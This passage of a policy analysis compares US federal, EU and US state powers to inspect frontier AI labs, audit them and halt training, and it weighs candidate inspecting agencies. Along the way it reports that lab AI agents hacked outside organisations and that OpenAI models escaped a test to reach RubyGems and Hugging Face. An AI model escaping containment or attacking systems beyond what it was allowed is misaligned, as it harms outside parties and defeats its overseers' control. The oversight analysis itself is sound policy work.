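Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. He accepts that no single step amounts to a licence, but he thinks the steps together work like one because the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and tells companies when they may release it. The export order against Anthropic showed every other lab what could follow a refusal, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

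People who agree on little else share his view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, uses much the same phrase. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), written by lawyers, describes a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

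The secrecy is central to Conner's objection. He points out that an administration could give one party's national committee a new model before an election and withhold it from the other. It could also hold back a company's model while clearing a competitor's. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this, since the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute that is now in court. In *The Many Open Questions*, a later article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) added that nobody outside knows which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the British AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch.

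Other critics say the review is too weak. Third Way, a centrist think tank, objects that labs "can walk away at any time" and wants Congress to make vetting mandatory, so that labs could not sell a model that failed. It also considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small.

Conner is largely right about release. A lab that wants to sell a model worldwide has little choice but to comply when the Commerce Department can cut off its foreign customers in an afternoon. Still, he relies mainly on two cases from one summer. In one of them, the government had to use export controls because it had no ordinary power to block a release. A lab more willing to fight could challenge such an order in court. Third Way is right about the law, and its complaint would matter most if a company refused to cooperate or an administration was unwilling to make threats.

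Neither description fits training. Threatening to delay a release gives an official leverage over a company that wants to release a model, but much less over one that plans to keep its best model for its own research. The threat could even encourage companies to use powerful models privately first, if only a release triggers a secret review.

Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and gives reasons that a court can review. Discretion lets the government act quickly, as it did with Anthropic, but companies can't tell in advance what will trigger an order, and a president can drop the whole system as easily as he created it. A pause meant to last for years would need a more durable basis.

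Conner and Anthropic both want Congress to give the government legal authority to restrict models. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear process set out in law. Neither asks for the power to stop training. Members of Congress have introduced bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of oversight.

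### The administration's case against braking

The administration doesn't want the power to stop training. In an interview on 12 October, Kupor argued that slowing down would not prevent other countries from advancing the technology, and that "There is no magical kill switch" (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Clayton wants companies to keep the government informed at each step, but without "holding people back". The June order opens with a promise not to stifle innovation through burdensome regulation.

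Kupor's argument is a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a pause shorter than the year or so that Chinese developers might need to catch up, and it doesn't apply to a mutual pause.

It also doesn't explain why officials shouldn't know about training runs, since reporting them to the government needn't slow anyone down. Kupor seems open to more checking. He said the force was looking for ways to verify companies' safety claims independently. He suggested that auditors might report to company boards, while officials could still check compliance and pursue enforcement. If the force recommends this in February and Congress or the president acts on it, federal officials could regularly see what happens inside the labs. Whether they would see training runs in progress would depend on what the auditors had to examine.

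### Outside assessors for the NSA's decisions

The most detailed plan for improving the June order covers how officials classify models. Under the order, the NSA director both helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

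The federation would have the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These non-profit organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities, cybersecurity experts and working relationships with the agencies involved. Federal officials would still make the final decision.

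The centres have an advantage over a consultancy such as Accenture because they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from a lab than from the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking. The extra step would also take time from a window of only 30 days.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a water company could then see whether it qualified, and the kind of favouritism Conner fears would be easier to spot. NIST could publish these criteria without revealing anything about the classified benchmark.

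Both changes would make the review fairer and probably more accurate, but it would not happen any earlier, because assessors would start work only when a developer chose to submit a model.

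## Inspection and audit powers in European and US state law

The European Union and three American states have some binding AI rules, so their officials don't have to rely on developers to volunteer their models. The EU's AI Act gives regulators the stronger powers, including access to a model's weights and the authority to keep the model off the European market. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, though Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028. None of these laws gives officials clear authority to stop a training run.

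### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this group. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over the companies that provide such models:

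1. It can request documents and other information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92).
3. It can request that the company reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

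The Commission can fine a company that refuses a measure under Article 93, even though the law calls these measures requests. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model can ask for its weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, with access up to or beyond the level the company gives its own employees. They can also make the company turn off logging of their activity, which would stop it from learning which tests they ran. This is much more than American testers can demand under the voluntary federal scheme. But the access covers only a particular model, and Article 92 of the AI Act mentions no right to enter a lab or read its researchers' messages.

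A fine takes time, because the company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. But even before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and has initial evidence that the company broke the Act. Such an order would resemble the American export order against Anthropic in June, except that the Commission would be using a power written for AI.

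### How far Brussels has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission's total of over 30 requests is therefore a poor measure of how closely it is examining dangerous models.

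On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Euronews, whose account Constantin (2026) repeated in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without independent confirmation, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The news agency AFP, in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, also named both companies among the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in a speech on 14 October that the office had sent requests about security and outside evaluation, but named no company.

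The published accounts mention no fine and no order to keep a model off the market. Brussels has also had trouble learning about incidents. Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Brussels acknowledged OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and reached RubyGems, a software distribution service. Staff may now be a better source of this information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

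The AI Office is small for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety, about a fifth of the 198 inspectors in the staffing estimate for six developers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office's legal powers are adequate but wants it to have more staff and political backing.

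### Can a European rule stop training in California?

The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A lab could argue that the law didn't yet apply to an ordinary training run, or even to an agent's escape from a closed test.

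The Commission has given at least two accounts of when the rules apply. It told Joana Soares that the duties of advanced providers apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The two statements are compatible if a company must manage risks throughout development but the Commission can enforce that duty only after a release or an escape, when the training run is probably over.

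Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say the current rules don't cover the research phase at all. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Joana Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a product goes on sale. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could produce the first court ruling on the question.

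It is even less certain that the Act covers private use inside a lab. A company whose employees in Dublin or Paris use an unreleased model has arguably put it into service in the EU. The company could reply that it built the model only for scientific research, which the Act also exempts. If only its staff in San Francisco used the model, the Commission would have a weaker case.

Even if the Act does apply, the Commission could only influence training indirectly, by threatening a company's European sales and fining it. That could work on a lab that wants to sell its next model in Europe. The most promising route may be Article 93, under which a company can offer to reduce a systemic risk and the Commission can make the offer binding. A lab facing a ban might promise to suspend a type of training until it had better safeguards, and the Commission could fine it for breaking that promise. Nobody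 has tried this, and the lab would have to agree. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests the more modest measure of restricting a model's internet access until the company fixes a safety problem.

Like the American review, a sales ban gives officials little leverage over a model the lab never intends to sell, such as the one behind most of the agents in the July attack. A company could also give up European sales of one model and keep training its successor. Pandit points out that a company under investigation can say it has shut a model down and moved to another.

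The US government could also obstruct European inspections. The EU needed months to arrange tests of Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* An American lab could face a European fine for refusing access to a model and an American penalty for granting it. It would probably obey the US government, which controls its offices and data centres.

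### The state laws compared

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a basic design. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's law covers models deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a lab can't avoid it by working in California.

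Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how it will assess and manage catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar except for the Illinois audits. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, cover the people who carry out checks.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
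|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Organisations that audit or assess AI |
| Who audits | The AI Office or experts it appoints, when it sees a need | No audit required | No audit required | An independent firm, every year from 2028 | Verification organisations and registered auditors |
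| Who pays the auditor | Presumably the Commission | Not applicable | Not applicable | The developer | Presumably whoever commissions the work |
| What developers disclose | Information on request; serious incidents; a summary of training data | Framework; reports on new models; incidents within 15 days | Framework; reports on new models; incidents within 72 hours | Framework; reports on new models; incidents within 72 hours; audit results | Nothing new; the state lists auditors in a registry |
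| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None for a developer that goes without an audit |
| Can anyone order training to stop? | No express power; the Commission can block sales in the EU | No | No | No | No |

The states may nonetheless learn things that the federal government doesn't. In Illinois, large developers must regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California has a similar rule. These summaries could cover a model months before its release, or one that the company never releases. But companies write the summaries themselves,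 and officials have no routine way to check them against company records.

New York has given oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can write detailed rules. It could use them to make companies' reports more useful, but it can't give itself the power to halt training, which the legislature left out.

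State legislatures have considered stronger laws. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties before training began and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. California is better placed than Brussels to regulate training directly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered there. The companies could move some of the work to another state, but moving thousands of researchers would be slow and expensive.

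The state penalties are tiny for the largest companies. A $3 million penalty equals about 40 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion a year. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, so a court case depends on one office's priorities.

### Auditors whom the audited company chooses

Illinois requires the developer to hire its own auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor who reports serious failures may lose next year's contract to a more lenient firm. The auditor may also hope to sell the company other services. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to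 the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors.

Under SB 315, developers choose their own auditors, with some safeguards. The auditor must be independent of the developer, and the law sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises. Publication lets outsiders criticise a superficial report.

California's new laws could supply some of what Illinois lacks. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. Neither law appears to require labs to hire an auditor, but Illinois will, and a lab that sells in both states could meet that requirement by choosing a firm from California's registry.

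The EU comes closest to removing the conflict of interest, because the Commission chooses the experts. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Accenture's contract with Anthropic would count against the firm even if the Commission wanted it to evaluate OpenAI. A company can object to an expert but cannot veto one. But many of the people who know frontier models best have recently worked for a lab, so applying these rules strictly could leave very few candidates.

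There is good evidence from pollution audits that the way auditors are hired matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment, economists and the state regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A state could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors from a registry. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because AI has no equivalent of a fixed limit on chimney smoke.

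Even a fully independent auditor in Illinois would have little to report about a pause. The audit checks compliance with the law, which largely means checking whether the company followed its own framework. An auditor can report that a company kept training a model past a certain level of danger only if the company had promised in its framework to stop there. The law may even discourage these promises, since a lab can be fined for breaking one but not for leaving it out.

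Annual audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. At the recent median pace, a leading lab would release about seven frontier models between audits.

### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

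The order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to pass a statute overriding the law, or the federal government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. A conflict would be difficult to show while federal review of frontier models is voluntary. New York has also made a conflict less likely by letting its new office accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of its own, according to Davis Polk.

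Illinois still passed SB 315 seven months after the order, and California passed its two audit laws in September. In early December 2026, with the New York and Illinois laws due to take effect on 1 January, it was still unclear whether Congress or the courts would override any of these state laws. Congress could replace them with a stronger federal law that let officials halt training. If it overrode them without a replacement, the United States would lose its only legal requirement for independent audits of frontier developers before the first audit took place.

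## Which agency should inspect

No official in Brussels, Washington or the American states has clear authority to stop a training run. If the US government wanted to enforce a pause, it would have to choose an agency to inspect the labs and probably ask Congress for new powers. That agency would need the legal right to enter a lab and compel answers, and staff who understand AI research and can keep it secret. It should also be independent of the AI companies and the White House. The agency or a partner would also need the power to stop training.

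The table rates seven candidates as they stood in early December 2026. None of them does well on every test.

| Candidate | Power to enter and compel | Technical expertise | Protecting secrets | Independence | Stop authority over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | None over private labs | Strong on hacking, unproven on AI research | Strong, despite some serious leaks | Weak: it wants to use the models | None |
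| FBI | Strong, but only with grounds for suspicion | Strong on break-ins, weak on AI research | Strong | Weak: the president can dismiss its director | None, though it can seize equipment |
| CAISSI | None: developers volunteer | Good, but very few staff | Fair | Weak: it answers informally to the White House | None |
| FTC | Strong for documents and testimony | Limited | Fair | Weak: its chairman helps lead the White House task force | Indirect, through consumer law |
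| Energy Department | None over AI labs | Good | Strong | Weak: it works with the labs | None |
| New regulator | Whatever Congress grants | None at first | Untested | Depends on its funding and leadership | Whatever Congress grants |
| International agency | Whatever a treaty grants | Borrowed from its members | Weak | Good towards any one company, weaker towards powerful members | Unlikely |

### The NSA

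The National Security Agency (NSA) was an early candidate. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering reviewing new models before release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) described one option, in which the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the director of national intelligence would oversee the reviews but would not necessarily be able to block a release. Dataconomy's *White House explores oversight rules for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were also discussing reviving CAISI (now CAISSI).

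The option had critics on several sides. Hatheway argued that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that intelligence agencies would concentrate on national security and neglect problems such as privacy. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that companies would in effect need the government's approval to release a model. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) thought that the administration had no legal authority to make vetting mandatory, but that CAISI and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, could run a voluntary version with their existing tools.

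The June executive order adopted part of this option by letting the NSA director decide which models the voluntary review covers. The other two offices would be poor inspectors because they mainly coordinate other agencies. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier 2026) questions whether the National Cyber Director has the tools even to coordinate.

The NSA has advantages as an inspector. Its staff are expert hackers, hold security clearances and work in buildings designed for secret material. As a foreign intelligence agency, it could also look for undeclared sites in other countries, which no civilian inspector could do.

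The NSA has no right to enter a private company, and it generally needs a court order to target Americans' communications. Congress could give it more power over labs, but inspectors covering a whole lab would read employees' messages, and many Americans would not want the NSA doing that. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

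The NSA also wants the models for itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The agency was already experimenting with a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. In June, the president directed intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA's director also heads US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. In answers published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), the nominee for the job wrote that this arrangement puts one commander in charge of results.

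An inspector who is waiting to use a model has a reason not to stop its training. The NSA has faced a similar conflict. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that its hackers could use it. Then someone leaked the agency's hacking tools, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The leak also counts against the NSA's otherwise good reputation for keeping secrets.

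Outsiders would find it hard to check the NSA's decisions. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that the June order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give GAO any role. She doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. China surely wouldn't, so the NSA would be a particularly bad agency to send inspectors abroad under a mutual pause. Its leadership is also insecure, since the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, says a politically motivated purge hit the agency's leaders in 2025.

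### The FBI

Proposals for the FBI to inspect AI labs are few and informal. The closest thing to one is a remark Trump made on 29 September. CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* reported that he praised self-regulation and added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI". He was describing existing powers, and nobody seems to have turned the remark into a bill or a detailed plan.

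The FBI has the strongest investigative powers of any candidate. Its agents can search a building, seize computers, recruit informants and, with a court's permission, listen to calls. It also investigates foreign spies, including those who steal from AI companies. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms.

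The FBI's investigative powers depend on suspicion. To get a search warrant, agents must show a judge probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. In national security cases they can act without evidence of a crime, but they need some sign of a threat. Routine inspections would mostly be of labs that have done nothing suspicious, and agents would have no grounds to enter those labs. Training a large model isn't a crime, so the FBI could help enforce a pause only after Congress had made it a crime to break one.

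If Congress did that, the FBI would be the obvious agency to look for undeclared sites inside the United States, but it would be much less suitable for daily work in the labs. According to FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic’s Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*, the bureau leads federal investigations of computer break-ins, so its agents could trace what a rogue AI agent did to another company's network. Judging whether an experiment would make a model more capable is a different task. The FBI has about 50 uses for AI itself, but it missed an April deadline to complete required risk checks on the most sensitive ones.

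FBI inspectors might also hear less from staff. Nuclear inspectors learn a lot from workers who bring them safety complaints, but an AI engineer with a safety concern might call a lawyer before speaking to an FBI agent.

The FBI doesn't license AI companies, so it can't order one to stop lawful work by withdrawing a licence. Agents might end a training run by seizing servers as evidence, but they couldn't stop the company from starting another. The director's ten-year term offers little protection from the White House, because the president can dismiss the director at any time, as Trump did with James Comey in 2017.

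### CAISSI

CAISSI has the most relevant experience, since it has spent years testing frontier models and has working relationships with the main developers. But it is poorly funded. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Third Way had earlier put it at $15 million.

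Even the higher figure, $10 million, is far too small to fund inspections. At the $500,000 per inspector assumed earlier, it would pay for 20 people if the centre did nothing else. The 300-person inspectorate estimated for six developers would cost 15 times as much. In six days at OpenAI, three outside investigators used AI credits worth 4% of the centre's annual budget.

The centre's leadership keeps changing. Officials hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also been acting director since then.

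The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations too. In May it was still releasing detailed findings, including one on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In June, news reports said the administration had told it to stop. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn American companies about unsafe Chinese models. He also wanted the NSA and the centre to work together, which suggests that hacking tests could stay secret while other findings are published.

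In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press later described the new reporting line as informal. Some people think the move could bring CAISSI more money and influence, while critics worry that officials will soften its findings to suit the AI industry.

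That worry would be more serious for an inspector enforcing a pause than for a tester. If the centre's staff reported that a company had broken the rules, the White House might not want to hear it, and a few phone calls could be enough to suppress an unpublished finding.

CAISI also has no power to enter a lab or stop a run, and NIST has traditionally set standards rather than enforced them. Giving the centre a regulator's powers might make developers less open with it. Developers give its testers models with the safeguards removed partly because a bad result has no automatic consequences. More money and a permanent director would solve the centre's most urgent problems, but wouldn't remove this trade-off between enforcement powers and developers' openness.

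### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has already used compulsory powers on AI labs. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the commission sought records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing material and privacy policies, and planned to question the companies' top executives.

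CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* said the companies' executives might have to testify before Congress. That seems mistaken, because witnesses who receive FTC subpoenas normally testify to the agency's investigators. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

The federal government can therefore make a lab hand over internal documents without a new law. But the commission works slowly and investigates conduct after it happens. It sent the demands three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investigation began before the commission knew of that attack and that METR, the non-profit evaluator, will also receive a request for information. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI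 Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that, as of early October, the commission had not said whether it had found any violation.

Consumer law is poorly suited to enforcing a pause, because the FTC must show that a company deceived people or harmed consumers unfairly, and a secret training run may do neither. The FTC would have its best case if a lab told the public that it had stopped training and then carried on, because the commission might be able to treat the statement as deceptive. It has also made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data, including Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, in 2021. It could perhaps demand something similar from a lab that lied about a pause, but not from one that had promised nothing.

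The FTC isn't very independent of the White House either. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump dismissed both of the commission's Democratic members in March 2025.

### The Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Energy Department for this role in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to join a federal testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

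The US Department of Energy may be well suited to inspecting frontier AI. It runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. It has thousands of scientists who are used to classified work, and it could test a dangerous model without sending the weights to an outside data centre. It is probably second only to the NSA among existing agencies at protecting technical secrets.

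The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not let the department stop training. A developer would have to take part in testing and hand over its data before releasing a model, but it could still release one that did badly in the tests. The daily fine of $1 million is also modest, since a company that takes in $40 billion a year earns that much in about 13 minutes. The bill does require the department to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, and that system could include stronger powers.

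The Energy Department is also a partner of the companies it would inspect. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to use AI in scientific research. Putting AI inspection there would recreate a conflict that Congress removed in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The commission's regulators became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and much of the rest later went to the Energy Department.

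### A new regulator

Congress could give a new agency every power in the table. The hard questions are who should pay for it, who should lead it and how soon it could open.

In July 2026 the administration considered creating an AI regulator that the industry would have helped to run. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop the plan, under which the regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that examines American stockbrokers and can fine or ban them. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about sudden government interventions that summer, and the plan was meant to provide clearer rules. It resembled a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which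 the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised.

An AI inspectorate could adopt FINRA's mandatory membership. Most brokers must belong to FINRA before they can deal with the public, so expulsion puts them out of business. But FINRA gets its funding from fees on more than 3,000 firms, and no single firm matters much to its budget. An AI version would depend on fees from five or six very large companies, which would also help write the standards.

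Representative Pramila Jayapal would give companies much less influence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which would require every AI company to hold a charter, as national banks do. A new National AI Charter Authority would oversee them, but Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, which includes every frontier developer. A charter would be a sound legal basis for stopping training, because a company without one couldn't operate. But votes in Congress on individual companies would attract intense lobbying. The framework also isn't yet a bill and doesn't define "AI company".

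Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CAISSI, part of the Commerce Department, to draft mandatory requirements and Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the same department, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. Fist and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act would also require developers to give the department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Inspectors need this early warning, and a Commerce office could probably start sooner than a wholly new agency.

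A new inspection agency would take time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. An agency's independence can also be fragile. Congress had protected the bureau's director from dismissal without good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020. In February 2025 an acting director chosen by Trump told the staff to stop nearly all their work. A hostile president could do much the same to an AI inspectorate.

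### An international agency

For a mutual pause, some researchers would like an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield describes how one might develop. National regulators would first require companies to announce large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval. The international agency would harmonise these national systems and check that they worked. It would start by testing models through the network of national AI institutes and agreeing on safeguards, and end with trial inspections of data centres.

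This order is sensible, but it means the agency couldn't inspect anything soon. Belfield was writing in 2024, and the American member of that network is now a small centre without a permanent director.

An international agency would be harder for one lab or government to control, though it would depend on its members for money and information. It would also struggle to keep secrets, because inspectors from many countries would see technology worth billions of dollars. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency can reject individual inspectors, and an AI agency would probably have to let its members do the same.

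The greatest weakness of an AI inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would be its lack of power to stop development. The IAEA can't close a reactor. If a country breaks its commitments, the IAEA reports it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any response. Both countries would probably insist on keeping that protection for their own AI companies.

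The Institute for Progress suggests a more modest alternative, in which countries' AI institutes build their technical capacity for verification together while each government keeps control of inspections on its own territory. This wouldn't prove to China that American labs had stopped, but inspectors who had trained with the same equipment could agree on joint visits more easily.

### Dividing the work

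The candidates' strengths are different enough that a government could divide the work among them. Here is one way to do it for a domestic pause:

1. **Technical inspectors**, from a larger CAISSI or a new regulator, would work in the labs and data centres, watch the jobs sent to the chips and read the experiment logs.
2. **Security agencies** would protect the sites and look for undeclared ones. The FBI would search at home and check inspectors for ties to foreign governments, while the NSA would look abroad and help labs to resist hackers.
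3. **A separate official or board** would receive the inspectors' reports and issue stop orders, which a court could review afterwards.

Under this arrangement, the NSA could use AI models without also judging them. FBI agents would enter a lab only when they suspected a crime, and lab staff could talk to the technical inspectors without feeling they were under criminal investigation. The person who signed a stop order would not have spent the past year working beside the lab's employees. Nuclear regulation already separates resident inspectors from the officials who order shutdowns.

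The Federation of American Scientists models its plan for outside assessors on FedRAMP, a programme in which assessors check cloud services but federal agencies make the final decision. Assessors who can't make the final decision may be easier to recruit from industry, because fewer people would suspect them of favouring a former employer.

Congress would have to choose the body that issues stop orders, and four proposals from 2025 and 2026 give different answers.

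| Proposal | Who could order a stop | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Powerful AI systems already offered to customers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The release or use of a model |
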